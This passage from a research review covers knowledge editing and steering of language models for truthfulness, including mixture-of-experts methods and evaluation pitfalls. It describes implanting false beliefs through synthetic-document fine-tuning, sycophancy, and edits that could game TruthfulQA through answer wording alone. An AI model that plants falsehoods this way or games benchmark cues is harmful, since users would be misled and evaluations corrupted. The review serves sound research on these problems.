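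An edit could also tie a subject to an answer without changing what the model treats as true. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that edits may work through hidden shortcuts, much as adversarial attacks do, and tests for these with simple negated questions. A model that has only linked France to a new capital would name that city even when completing "The capital of France is not".

### When the old answer returns

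In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited a model to name Donald Trump as US president. The edited model gave the new answer to the prompt "The President of the United States is", but went back to Joe Biden when they put the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the prompt. Xie and colleagues call this superficial editing.

In Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit had 100% efficacy on plain prompts, but adding text before the prompt could bring back the old answer. The old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after a Wikipedia summary about it, 68.2% after it was repeated several times, and 34.5% after a question containing it.

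These rates don't apply to edits in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only the prompts that had already brought back the old answer after an edit with ROME, MEMIT or an older method called MEND. This selection should make those three methods look worse, yet with Wikipedia summaries AlphaEdit did worse than all of them (ROME reverted in 55.0% of cases). AlphaEdit's better protection of other facts therefore did not make its edits harder to undo.

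Xie and colleagues trace the reversal mainly to attention heads in the later layers. After ROME edits to Llama-3-8B, silencing the most important of these heads lowered the old answer's average probability from 57% to 36% and raised the new answer's from 16% to 21%. They conclude that the heads carry the original knowledge. But all three kinds of added text contain the old answer, so the heads may instead copy it from the prompt. Adding text about an unrelated wrong answer would help distinguish copying from recall.

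*Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) finds that text earlier in the context can also weaken edits made by many methods, especially when that text comes from the user. Its own method, CoRE, limits unnecessary weight changes and is less affected.

CounterFact edits replace true answers with false ones, so reversing them mostly restored the truth. An edit that corrects an error might last longer, because the rest of the model's knowledge supports it. But it might also fail in the same way whenever a user mentions the old error, which is when the correction matters most.

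### How deeply a model adopts a new fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model uses an implanted fact the way it uses ordinary knowledge. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama-3.3-70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. They compared AlphaEdit with persuasive prompts and with fine-tuning on synthetic documents. To make the documents, they had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other texts that presented the false fact as true. They then fine-tuned Llama on these and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

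The tests covered much more than recall. In one, the model had to write code for a smart oven, and in another it had to estimate the maintenance budget of bakeries, which depends on how hot the ovens run. In other tests, a second model argued against the fact for four turns, or the instructions included a warning that the model had learned something false.

AlphaEdit did poorly on all the tests, often implanting one aspect or consequence of a fact but no coherent belief. Models given the fact in a prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Models taught the fact through document training usually used it in related tasks and kept to it under pressure, except when it contradicted basic knowledge, as does the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

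The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, which replaces one object with another. Slocum and colleagues' facts were descriptions several paragraphs long, which they had to break into many short statements. But giving AlphaEdit more rewordings of each statement did not consistently help.

The size of the weight change seems to matter less than the variety of the training documents. When Slocum and colleagues restricted document training to rank-one updates, the model still adopted the facts, though it needed ten passes over the data instead of one. Training on paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as training on varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for indirect consequences. An MLP edit trained on varied documents might therefore implant facts more deeply than AlphaEdit, but the comparison did not include one.

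### Whether single corrections could add up

Thousands of corrections would make a model more truthful overall only if they covered most of its errors, they did not interfere with each other, and each one fixed more answers than it made wrong, but the evidence is against all three conditions.

Huang and colleagues found more than 12,000 errors in each model using a single collection of Wikidata facts, while AlphaEdit begins to fail after about 5,000 edits. Adding experts leaves the original weights unchanged, but MEMoE lost much of its accuracy after 1,000 edits. Training on documents costs more. Slocum and colleagues put the cost of writing the documents at $16 to $80 per fact, depending on the model that writes them. At that rate, 12,600 corrections would cost between $200,000 and $1 million, though plausible facts need fewer documents and one document could probably cover several facts.

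Damage to related facts could cancel the gains from editing. Suppose 100 edits, each about a different subject, fix 80 errors but change 60% of the model's answers to other questions about those subjects, and half of the changed answers were right before. Up to 30 right answers become wrong if there is one such question per subject, and up to 90 if there are three, in which case the model could become less accurate overall.

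There is little reason to expect that correcting some errors will fix others. On HalluEditBench, corrections barely carried over to other questions about the same fact. When Sun and colleagues adapted AlphaEdit to general truthfulness, TruthfulQA scores hardly changed. A direct test would be to correct a few thousand verified errors and then count the model's false answers to questions the corrections didn't cover.

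Single-fact editing makes more sense for a short list of known errors, such as the name of an official who has left office. Even then, stating the correction in the prompt scored higher on HalluEditBench than ROME or MEMIT in efficacy, generalisation and locality. But models given the correction in the prompt abandoned it more easily when a user repeatedly told them they were wrong, while ROME and MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B held for ten rounds of such objections.

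## Editing and steering models whose MLP layers are already split into experts

Nearly all the edits described so far act on dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP in each layer. Many recent open-weight models, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, have mixture-of-experts layers instead. Each of these layers contains many smaller MLPs, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Researchers can therefore change what an expert computes or which experts process a token.

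### How the router chooses experts

A mixture-of-experts layer has an extra matrix W_r, the router, with one row per expert. For a token's vector h, the layer computes

p = softmax(W_r h)

output = p̃₁ Expert₁(h) + p̃₂ Expert₂(h) + …

The sum covers only the k experts with the highest probabilities, and the weights p̃ are those probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. Each expert is an ordinary gated MLP with its own neurons and value vectors. For each token, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of the 128 experts in each layer, so each expert processes one token in 16 on average. Some models also have shared experts, which process every token.

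Suppose a layer has four experts with probabilities 0.40, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.05, and k is 2. The first two experts process the token, with weights 0.57 and 0.43.

Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, explain why fact edits designed for a dense MLP do not carry over directly. Updating every expert multiplies the computation by the number of experts, which is 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Updating a single expert takes less computation but is unreliable, because the effect depends on the weight the router gives that expert. In the example, changing the layer's output by 1.0 through the first expert alone would require changing that expert's output by 1.75. If the question were reworded and the router sent the token to the second and third experts instead, the correction would have no effect.

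An edit can also change routing in later layers, because their routers take the altered residual stream as input. If the third expert's score rose by just 0.2, that expert would replace the second. A small edit in one layer can therefore cause a much larger change in the next.

### Changing facts while keeping routing stable

MoEEdit extends AlphaEdit, a dense-model method that restricts an update to directions that the model barely uses for prompts about reference facts. MoEEdit computes a separate projection for each expert, so the layer's output for those prompts stays nearly the same, and so do the inputs to later routers. To divide a correction among the experts, it solves for each expert's update in turn while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for several passes.

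Gu and colleagues made 1,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 50. Maksimov, Aletov and colleagues (2026) later repeated the test in *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates*. The table includes UnKE, a method adapted from dense models.

| | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, unedited | 13.3 | 15.1 | 84.5 |
| UnKE | 89.3 | 82.9 | 48.2 |
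| MoEEdit | 99.3 | 94.1 | 81.0 |
| MoEEdit, repeated | 97.9 | 86.5 | 83.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, unedited | 11.8 | 14.7 | 84.5 |
| UnKE | 78.0 | 44.4 | 73.9 |
| MoEEdit | 95.9 | 44.1 | 81.1 |
| MoEEdit, repeated | 96.9 | 38.8 | 80.9 |

MoEEdit changed the target answers while leaving most answers about similar subjects unchanged. On GPT-OSS-20B, however, fewer than half of its edits carried over to reworded prompts, compared with 58.4% for plain fine-tuning. As in the tests on dense models, CounterFact scores measure how well a method controls a model's answers, not whether it makes them more truthful.

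MoEEdit also kept routing much more stable. Gu and colleagues measured the Jaccard similarity between the experts chosen for each token in Qwen3-30B-A3B before and after editing. The similarity was 87–90% with MoEEdit, about 73% without the projection, and 24–31% after plain fine-tuning. Of the eight experts chosen per token, roughly 7.5, 6.8 and 3 to 4 stayed the same, respectively.

It is less clear how much stable routing contributes to the edit scores. MoEEdit was compared mostly with forms of fine-tuning, and not with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. When Maksimov and colleagues adapted MEMIT more directly, it reached 94.8% efficacy, 69.7% generalisation and 83.7% specificity on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Much of MoEEdit's lead over fine-tuning may therefore come from solving for the weights directly. Maksimov and colleagues' own method, MoTE, looks for an update in a compressed form that all the experts share.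 It cut the time to compute 1,000 edits from 477 to 77 seconds, but scored slightly lower than MoEEdit on this model.

### Steering while keeping routing stable

Steering vectors can disturb routing too, because adding a vector u to a router's input changes the router's scores by W_r u. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) removes the part of u that changes these scores, so that W_r u becomes zero. This leaves most directions available, because the scores of a router with 128 experts depend on at most 128 dimensions of a space of perhaps 2,000. The steering can still affect later routers after passing through other layers, so the method also runs the unedited model and uses its router scores to correct selected later layers.

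Zhang and colleagues built the vectors from 200 TruthfulQA questions and tested them on 200 others. Average MC1 across six models rose from 41.0% to 58.6%, while an older steering method reached 42.2%. Protecting the routing may explain only part of this gain. The protected method reached 46.5% when the vector was a simple difference of averages. The remaining 12 points came from computing the vector in a way that also accounts for how activations vary within each group. The comparison did not include this vector without routing protection.

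Steering was much less precise than MoEEdit for changing facts. On CounterFact, it raised efficacy from 16.8% to 96.3%, but the share of neighbouring facts for which the model still preferred the original answer fell from 85.0% to 22.9%. A fixed vector pushes the model towards the new answer even when the question is about a different subject, and keeping the same experts active does not prevent this.

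### Steering by changing the router's scores

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, took the opposite approach and changed the routing deliberately. Their method, SteerMoE, which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, first looks for experts linked to a behaviour. To find experts linked to using a supplied document, they gave a model questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with and without the passage containing the answer. For each expert, they computed

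Δ = (activation rate with the passage) − (activation rate without it)

They counted only the question's tokens, which are the same in both versions. An expert active on 30% of these tokens with the passage and 12% without it would score 0.18.

To make the model rely more on documents, SteerMoE promotes the experts with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. It puts the router's scores on a common logarithmic scale, then sets a promoted expert's score just above the highest and a suppressed expert's just below the lowest. Fayyaz and colleagues call this soft steering because other experts still contribute, but the change can be large. In the four-expert example, promoting the last expert would raise its weight from zero to about 0.50 and remove the second expert from the mixture.

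Fayyaz and colleagues report faithfulness gains of up to 27% across six models. The largest gain in the three models below was 17 percentage points.

| Accuracy before → after steering | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-120B | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents conflict | 28 → 45 | 74 → 88 | 40 → 45 |
| Answer missing from document | 47 → 59 | 37 → 43 | 26 → 38 |
| Altered facts, FaithEval | 52 → 57 | 35 → 42 | 68 → 70 |
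| Altered facts, CF-TriviaQA | 81 → 85 | 52 → 64 | 82 → 82 |
| Altered facts, MQuAKE | 81 → 97 | 83 → 97 | 97 → 94 |
| Control, MCTest | 95 → 95 | 95 → 98 | 84 → 83 |

These gains are in faithfulness to a supplied text rather than truthfulness about the world. Three of the five tests reward the model for repeating a false statement. Given a document stating that Google developed the iPod, the unedited Qwen3 answered "Apple" and the steered model answered "Google". Steering could still make a system more truthful if its documents are more reliable than the model's memory. The test with missing answers also rewards the model for reporting that the answer isn't in the document. The control test, MCTest, also consists of questions about supplied stories, so it doesn't show whether steering harms recall from memory.

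Hu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening Dormant Experts*, changed routing to improve recall itself. They argue that routers favour common patterns and often pass over experts that hold rare facts. To find such experts, they removed one expert at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted difficult tokens. The selection score then becomes

router probability + 0.1 × (expert's importance, scaled from 0 to 1)

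The method also activates more experts in the layers that matter most for difficult tokens and fewer elsewhere, keeping the total number of active experts about the same. It raised accuracy by 3.1% on average across TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and FACTOR, which tests whether a model prefers a true continuation to false ones.

The most important expert in a layer gets a bonus of 0.1. With 128 experts, the average router probability is about 0.008, so this bonus is more than 12 times the average. Hu and colleagues describe it as a subtle adjustment, but the expert would probably be active on most tokens, including those that have nothing to do with rare facts.

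Changing the routing may also affect a model's probabilities without affecting its answers. Athmaram, Rao and Ma (2026), in *What MoE Routing Controls*, raised the scores of experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B often used for particular kinds of token. Promoting the experts for clock times made the model write digits instead of code, raising the share of digits in its output from 9% to 79%. Promoting the experts for religion made religious words about seven times as likely as promoting random experts did, but barely changed the text. Digits make further digits more likely, which may be why only the effect on digits grew as the model wrote. A true answer might behave more like a topic than a format, in which case routing changes could raise multiple-choice scores, which depend only on probabilities, more than they improve written answers.

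### Contrasting reliable and unreliable experts

Another approach leaves the weights and routing unchanged and compares the experts' predictions. DoLa relies on a model's predictions changing between its early and late layers. Fang, Tian and colleagues (*Knowledge Injection Exists in MoE?*, 2026) tested whether this happens in mixture-of-experts models. They converted each layer's hidden state into next-token probabilities and measured their distance from the model's final prediction.

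In LLaMA-MoE and Mixtral, which have no shared experts, predictions from early layers were far from the final prediction, and the distance dropped sharply in the higher layers. In DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE, which have shared experts, the distance stayed low throughout. OpenMoE, a third model with shared experts, also showed no drop even though it has as many layers as Mixtral and is similar in size, so depth and size probably do not explain the difference. However, this pattern did not predict well where DoLa would work. DoLa scored below ordinary decoding on all six tests with Qwen-MoE, as expected, but also on four of six with LLaMA-MoE.

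Fang and colleagues then compared which experts were active when a model answered correctly and when a system prompt told it to give incorrect answers. In every model, the difference was largest in the higher layers. Because the questions were the same, they attribute the difference to whether the output was factual. But the system prompts differed, and a model told to give incorrect answers may route tokens differently from one that makes a mistake without being told to. The result is weak evidence that particular experts cause ordinary hallucinations.

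Their method, expert-aware contrast decoding (EAACD), does not use a fixed list of unreliable experts. At each token, it

1. groups the final layer's experts by how similar their predictions are;
2. treats the group with the best combination of confidence and agreement as reliable;
3. hides the most influential words of the prompt and runs the other experts again, which makes their predictions worse;
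4. subtracts these predictions from the reliable group's, and mixes the result with the original prediction, giving it more weight when the model is uncertain.

For the question "What color is the sun when viewed from space?", the correct answer begins with "all" (all colours mixed). The reliable experts assigned "all" a probability of 0.62 and "yellow" 0.34, while the other experts assigned "all" 0.37 and "yellow" 0.54. After the method hid the word "sun", the other experts assigned "all" 0.01 and "yellow" 0.68. Subtracting their log-probabilities from those of the reliable experts widens the lead of "all" over "yellow" from 0.6 to 4.8. With the full prompt, the lead would have grown only to 1.0.

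| Accuracy | LLaMA-MoE: ordinary | Best rival | EAACD | Qwen-MoE: ordinary | Best rival | EAACD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-FACTOR | 50.9 | 61.0 | 63.6 | 52.5 | 58.9 | 61.0 |
| News-FACTOR | 41.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 75.9 |
| Wiki-FACTOR | 29.8 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 55.2 | 57.3 | 58.5 |
| HellaSwag | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.8 | 58.3 | 64.6 | 77.5 |
| StrategyQA | 52.0 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 61.8 | 56.9 | 62.3 |
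| MathQA | 18.6 | 21.7 | 22.6 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 28.3 |

Fang and colleagues report that EAACD scored best on every test, but it usually beat the best rival by only one to four points. The largest lead, 13 points on HellaSwag, is on a test of plausible continuations rather than facts. That lead also depended on the agreement part of the reliability score. Without it, Qwen-MoE's accuracy on HellaSwag fell to 58.3%, the same as with ordinary decoding. Fang and colleagues used TruthfulQA to study the experts but not to test the method. EAACD also took 10–26% longer than another contrast method for mixture-of-experts models.

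### Subtracting agreement with the user

In *THESIS-MoE*, Hassani, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to change its answer to match a belief the user has stated. They showed three models the same multiple-choice items with and without a stated belief. The average difference in activations between the two versions gives a belief direction d. They measured sycophancy as the belief push, which is how much the stated belief increases the agreeing answer's lead over the other answer. This measure doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that is wrong both with and without the belief can still score perfectly.

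They compared three ways of removing the direction from the output o of selected experts, attention heads and whole layers. Here d̂ is d scaled to length 1, and c sets the strength:

- The constant edit computes o − cd.
- The conditional edit computes o − c(o · d̂)d̂, which removes more when the output points further along the direction.
- The learned gate computes o − (1 − m)cd, where m is a number between 0 and 1 that the gate calculates from the activation.

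Training rewards the gate for reducing how much a stated belief pushes the model's answers, while keeping factual knowledge, general predictions and answers to prompts that state no belief close to the original. IMAE's gate instead learns to open for factual tokens.

The table gives results for OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and Granite, in that order. Scores on the three benchmarks are percentages of the unedited model's score.

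| | Constant edit | Conditional edit | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief push removed | 42 / 31 / 38 | 77 / 87 / 60 | 90 / 63 / 32 |
| TruthfulQA | 101 / 98 / 93 | 102 / 86 / 66 | 98 / 96 / 96 |
| MMLU | 92 / 93 / 99 | 86 / 85 / 80 | 82 / 85 / 89 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 72 / 65 / 75 | 100 / 92 / 103 | 115 / 111 / 115 |

The conditional edit removed much more of the belief push than the constant edit and preserved mathematical performance better, so Hassani and colleagues conclude that conditional edits offer a better trade-off. But the conditional edit lowered MMLU scores more in all three models and TruthfulQA scores more in two. Granite lost a third of its TruthfulQA score, so an edit meant to stop a model from deferring to users' beliefs can make it much worse at rejecting common myths.

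A possible reason is that outputs point partly along d even when no user has stated a belief. Suppose a component's output along d̂ is 5 without a stated belief and 7 with one, and c is 1. The constant edit gives 3 and 5, so the outputs still differ by 2. The conditional edit gives 0 in both cases, which removes the difference but also removes the 5 units of output that are there without a stated belief. Those 5 units may carry information the model needs for other questions.

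The gate recovered most of the loss on TruthfulQA, bringing Granite back to 96%. Part of that recovery may reflect a weaker edit, since the gate removed only 32% of Granite's belief push, less than the constant edit did. On OLMoE, the gate removed 90% of the belief push with little loss on TruthfulQA, though MMLU fell to 82%. Hassani and colleagues suggest sampling variation or low baselines as possible causes of the GSM8K scores above 100%, and do not interpret those scores as better reasoning.

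Changing the routing worked less well than these edits. Lowering the router's weights for experts associated with stated beliefs removed 23–41% of the push and reduced GSM8K scores to 68–85% of baseline. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the search found no individual experts responsible for sycophancy, but the conditional edit still removed 87% of the push by acting on attention and whole expert layers. All three edits acted only at the token where the model chooses an answer, so their effect on longer replies is unknown.

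## Whether the gains survive other tests

Most MLP edits that seem to make models more truthful showed gains on TruthfulQA, often only on its multiple-choice version. A higher score may mean that a model writes fewer falsehoods, but it can also come from the model favoring certain phrasings or declining to answer more often. In a controlled study from 2026, several well-known methods that change a model's activations or token scores gave no detectable improvement on a current model, while asking the model to reason first gave a large one.

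### Ranking answers and writing them

The TruthfulQA results for IMAE, Steer2Edit and LASER show only how models rank or label supplied answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that a model choosing from a list only has to tell the correct answer from a few wrong ones, while a model writing an answer has to produce the correct one itself. In one of their examples, DeepSeek-V3 picked the right option but answered wrongly when it saw the question without the options.

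Chandak and colleagues compared multiple-choice results with written answers on difficult mathematics questions, because software can check written answers to these. They measured agreement with Scott's π, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For Qwen2.5-7B, multiple-choice results agreed with the software's checks at only 0.26, mostly because the model chose correct options for questions it could not answer without seeing the options. Agreement rose to 0.97 when a second model, with only 1.7 billion parameters, graded each written answer against a reference answer.

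The gap may be different for TruthfulQA, where the usual scores come from the probabilities a model assigns to answer options that are not presented together. But *Truth Knows No Language* (2025) found, in a comparison covering several languages, that a trained judge model matched human ratings much better than MC2, one of these probability-based scores. A gain on MC2 is therefore weak evidence that an edited model would write more truthful answers.

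### Patterns in the answers

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that simple rules could in theory answer 79.6% of TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from the answer options alone. Only one option is correct, so two options with the same meaning must both be wrong. For a question about the song "Puff the Magic Dragon", one option is that the song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, which rules out both. Picking the odd one out also works well, because the false options often resemble each other. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules to 256 questions, it got about two-thirds right, compared with 22% for guessing.

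The benchmark's team responded in January 2025 with the binary-choice version, described in *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*. Each question has one true and one false answer. The team chose false answers that state the misconception and, where possible, match the true answer in format and length. Scores on the old and new versions correlated closely, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. The team concluded that models had probably not been using the shortcuts and that past results were likely valid. The higher scores only weakly support this, because random guessing scores 50% with two options and about 23% on MC1.

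A stronger reason to doubt that these shortcuts explain the gains from MLP edits is that the shortcuts require comparing the options, but standard MC1 scoring shows the model only one answer at a time.

Patterns in the wording of individual answers are harder to dismiss. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) gave a simple classifier six features of each answer, including its length, number of negations and amount of hedging. The classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers in the binary-choice version correctly without seeing the questions. Negation was the most useful cue. According to the paper's project page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. Picking the answer that opens with a negation, and guessing when both or neither do, would therefore be right about 60% of the time (50 + (25 − 6)/2).

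An edit could exploit this pattern even when the model processes one answer at a time. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a true answer that begins with "No" and 0.3 to a false answer that begins with "Yes". An edit that makes "No" more likely on every question might reverse these probabilities. MC1 for this question would then rise from 0 to 1, although the edit added no information about it. Ten neurons in Qwen3.5-2B show that such an edit is possible, because amplifying them makes the model object to false claims.

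The patterns are much stronger in HaluEval, whose false answers Kadotani and colleagues used to train IMAE. The six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 there, mainly because false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3. IMAE's training filter keeps any token that the anti-expert makes much more probable, whether it is false or just typical of HaluEval's style, so the added units may have learned some style as well as falsehoods. A simple preference for short answers probably does not explain IMAE's gain, because true answers in TruthfulQA tend to be slightly longer than false ones. Other differences in style could still contribute.

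Namjoo and colleagues also made a cleaner benchmark by removing the question pairs that contributed most to these patterns. On the remaining 476 pairs, their classifier did barely better than chance (AUROC 0.528), and 14 open-weight models ranked nearly the same as on the full set. The patterns seem to have had little effect on comparisons between models, but they could still account for a gain of two or three points from editing a single model. Testing edited models on the 476 pairs would be an easy way to check this.

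### How DoLa and contrastive decoding work

DoLa and contrastive decoding leave a model's weights unchanged and adjust its token scores as it writes. Contrastive decoding subtracts the scores of a weaker model from those of a stronger one. DoLa needs only one model. It converts the hidden state of an earlier layer into next-token probabilities and gives each plausible token the score

log p_final − log p_early

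Suppose the final layer gives Sydney a probability of 0.45 and Canberra 0.40, while an earlier layer gives Sydney 0.40 and Canberra 0.10. Sydney's probability has grown by a factor of 1.1 and Canberra's by a factor of 4, so DoLa outputs Canberra. The method is based on the assumption that later layers add factual knowledge to an earlier prediction of what sounds plausible.

DoLa's reported gains of 12 to 17 points on TruthfulQA came from tests on the original LLaMA models, which had no instruction training. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) examined whether instruction-tuned models show similar gains.

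### A controlled study of 15 methods

Sun, an independent researcher who was not involved in Steer2Edit, published the first version of the study in June 2026 and later extended it. It covers 15 methods, five models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and three benchmarks (TruthfulQA, HaluEval and TriviaQA), but not every combination. Most of the results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model wrote its own answers, and Llama-3.3-70B judged whether each was truthful and whether it was informative.

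The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that passed on both counts. The baseline is greedy decoding on the same questions.

| | Questions | Baseline | With the method | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoLa, best of 7 settings | 200 | 61.0 | 60.0 | −1.0 |
| ITI, best of 4 settings | 100 | 58.0 | 56.0 | −2.0 |
| Contrastive decoding | 100 | 59.0 | 57.0 | −2.0 |
| HiddenSteer, a learned adapter | 200 | 56.5 | 52.5 | −4.0 |
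| LoRA | 100 | 59.0 | 49.0 | −10.0 |
| TRACE-LD, a learned adapter | 817 | 61.1 | 59.1 | −2.0 |
| Slightly random sampling | 817 | 61.1 | 62.1 | +1.0 |
| Self-critique | 817 | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 73.0 | +12.0 |
| Short chain-of-thought prompt | 200 | 61.0 | 75.0 | +14.0 |

The small losses for DoLa, ITI and contrastive decoding may be due to chance. With 100 questions, the 95% interval for one comparison ran from −13 to +5 points. Sun also wrote new code for DoLa because the official version did not support Llama 3. The evidence on TRACE-LD is stronger because Sun tested it on every question. Its interval of −4.9 to +1.1 points rules out all but a small benefit in this set-up. On 500 HaluEval questions, TRACE-LD lowered the score by 5.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance.

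Other researchers obtained similar results for DoLa. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Decoding for Improving Truthfulness in Open-ended Generation*, used a different judge to score written answers from two Qwen2.5 models and a Mistral model. On TruthfulQA, DoLa changed the product of truthfulness and informativeness by 0.0, 1.0 and 0.2 points. On two other question sets, the changes ranged from −0.4 to +1.6.

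Contrastive decoding shows how refusals can look like an improvement in truthfulness. In Sun's test, it raised the share of truthful answers from 66% to 93%, but the share of informative answers fell from 69% to 61%, and the share that were both fell slightly. From the weakest setting to the strongest, the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42% and the share that were both fell from 66% to 40%, with no clear trend in truthfulness.

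### Prompting as a baseline

A chain-of-thought prompt, which asks a model to reason step by step before it answers, raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on 500 TriviaQA questions from 75.6% to 81.2%, so its benefit was not limited to questions about popular myths. A prompt that told the model to act as a fact-checker and consider common beliefs reached 80.2% on all 817 TruthfulQA questions, 19.1 points above the baseline. Sun left this prompt out of the main comparison because it describes almost exactly what the benchmark tests.

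The prompting gains also did not extend to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 75.5% on TruthfulQA with chain-of-thought and 76.1% without it. On Llama, reasoning may not be the only cause of the gains, because the short version produced answers less than half as long as the baseline's, and a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be false. Testing a prompt that asked only for a brief answer would help separate the effect of reasoning from that of length.

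Self-critique, in which the model reviews and rewrites its first answer, is less convincing. Sun later had two other models judge the same answers:

| Judge | First answers | Revised answers | Change | Longer revisions | Shorter revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.1 | 64.1 | +3.1 | +7.1 | −1.0 |
| Qwen-235B | 50.9 | 53.6 | +2.7 | +4.2 | +1.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 | 35.5 | −3.9 | −7.4 | 0.0 |

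The judges disagreed mainly about revisions that were longer than the first answer. Revisions could be up to 256 tokens long, twice the limit for first answers, and 595 of the 817 first answers stopped mid-sentence. One judge may reward a revision for being complete, while a stricter judge finds more false claims in it. Sun had no human ratings to show which judge was right. Sun also couldn't run the same check on the chain-of-thought answers, because their text had not been kept.

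This problem affects all recent scores for written TruthfulQA answers. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the original GPT-3 judge is no longer supported, so research groups now choose their own judges. Scores also depend on how the judge's instructions are worded. Three sets of instructions gave the same 100 answers scores of 76%, 80% and 83%.

### What carries over to MLP edits

Sun does not describe any of the 15 methods as an edit to MLP layers. DoLa, contrastive decoding and TRACE-LD change the final token scores, and ITI changes attention heads. LoRA can modify MLP matrices. Sun does not say which matrices it modified here, but LoRA's 6.8 million parameters match rank-16 updates to the query and value matrices in all 32 attention layers, which is a common choice.

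TRACE-LD is the method in the study most similar to IMAE. Like IMAE, it leaves the original model frozen, learns from HaluEval and uses a gate to control its corrections. TRACE-LD's gate had an average value of 0.997, so it was almost always open, and more than half of the words the method changed were function words such as "the". IMAE explicitly trains its gate to close on such words, but nobody has published the gate's values on real text. IMAE also adds more than a billion parameters across all layers, while TRACE-LD adds 2.3 million at the output. TRACE-LD's failure is a reason for caution about IMAE, but it doesn't show that IMAE would fail.

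The lessons about measurement apply more directly to MLP edits. A gain of two or three points on TruthfulQA could come entirely from the choice of judge or a change in refusals. An edit also needs to be compared with prompting. Sun estimates that the short chain-of-thought prompt takes about half as much computation as the baseline, because the answers are shorter, whereas IMAE needs extra time and memory.

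### Training and testing on similar questions

Many methods learn from one part of TruthfulQA and report results on another. For instance, Zhan and colleagues fitted their attention edits on 326 of its questions, used 82 for tuning, and tested on the other 409. This split prevents a method from memorising the test questions, but the same people wrote both parts, which contain the same patterns.

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on half of TruthfulQA's binary-choice answer pairs, without the questions. It then identified the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs, again without seeing the questions, so it could not have judged whether an answer fitted its question. A steering vector computed from half of TruthfulQA could pick up some of the same cues in the answers.

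*Judging by the Cover* tests classifiers on 131 questions where the false answer has features typical of true ones, such as an opening negation. A Llama-3.2-3B classifier trained on TruthfulQA chose the true answer only 26.7% of the time, far worse than guessing. After training on the cleaned version of TruthfulQA, it scored 45.0%.

Overlap between training and test questions may inflate scores further. An earlier version of TRACE-LD, trained on TruthfulQA pairs that included 27% of the test questions, gained 7.5 points, while the version trained on HaluEval lost 2.0. Sun warns that the two runs also differed in how they generated answers. In a separate test with a simpler adapter, overlap did not improve scores.

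IMAE avoids this problem by training on HaluEval and testing on TruthfulQA. Zhan and colleagues addressed it by also testing their edits on two other datasets. Such a transfer test is more informative than a larger gain on held-out TruthfulQA questions.

### Recall tests that penalise wrong guesses

A good TruthfulQA score is weak evidence of ordinary factual recall. *Geometric Metrics and LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A judge rated 70% of its TruthfulQA answers truthful, but the model answered only 4% of the questions correctly on SimpleQA, a test of short, obscure facts.

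Plain accuracy on a recall test has a drawback, because it rewards guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, therefore introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics with the score

100 × (correct answers − wrong answers) / all questions

Declining to answer scores zero. If a model has probability p of being right, a guess adds p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so answering raises the expected score only when p is above one half.

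Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions right and 60 wrong, which gives a score of −20 (right answers minus wrong ones). One edit makes it decline 20 questions that it would have got wrong, and the score rises to 0. Another makes it decline 20 questions at random, losing 8 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and the score rises only to −16. The score therefore favors edits that make the model decline questions it would have got wrong. But a weak model can still improve its score by declining at random, and one that declined everything would score 0. Researchers testing edits on small models should therefore report accuracy as well.

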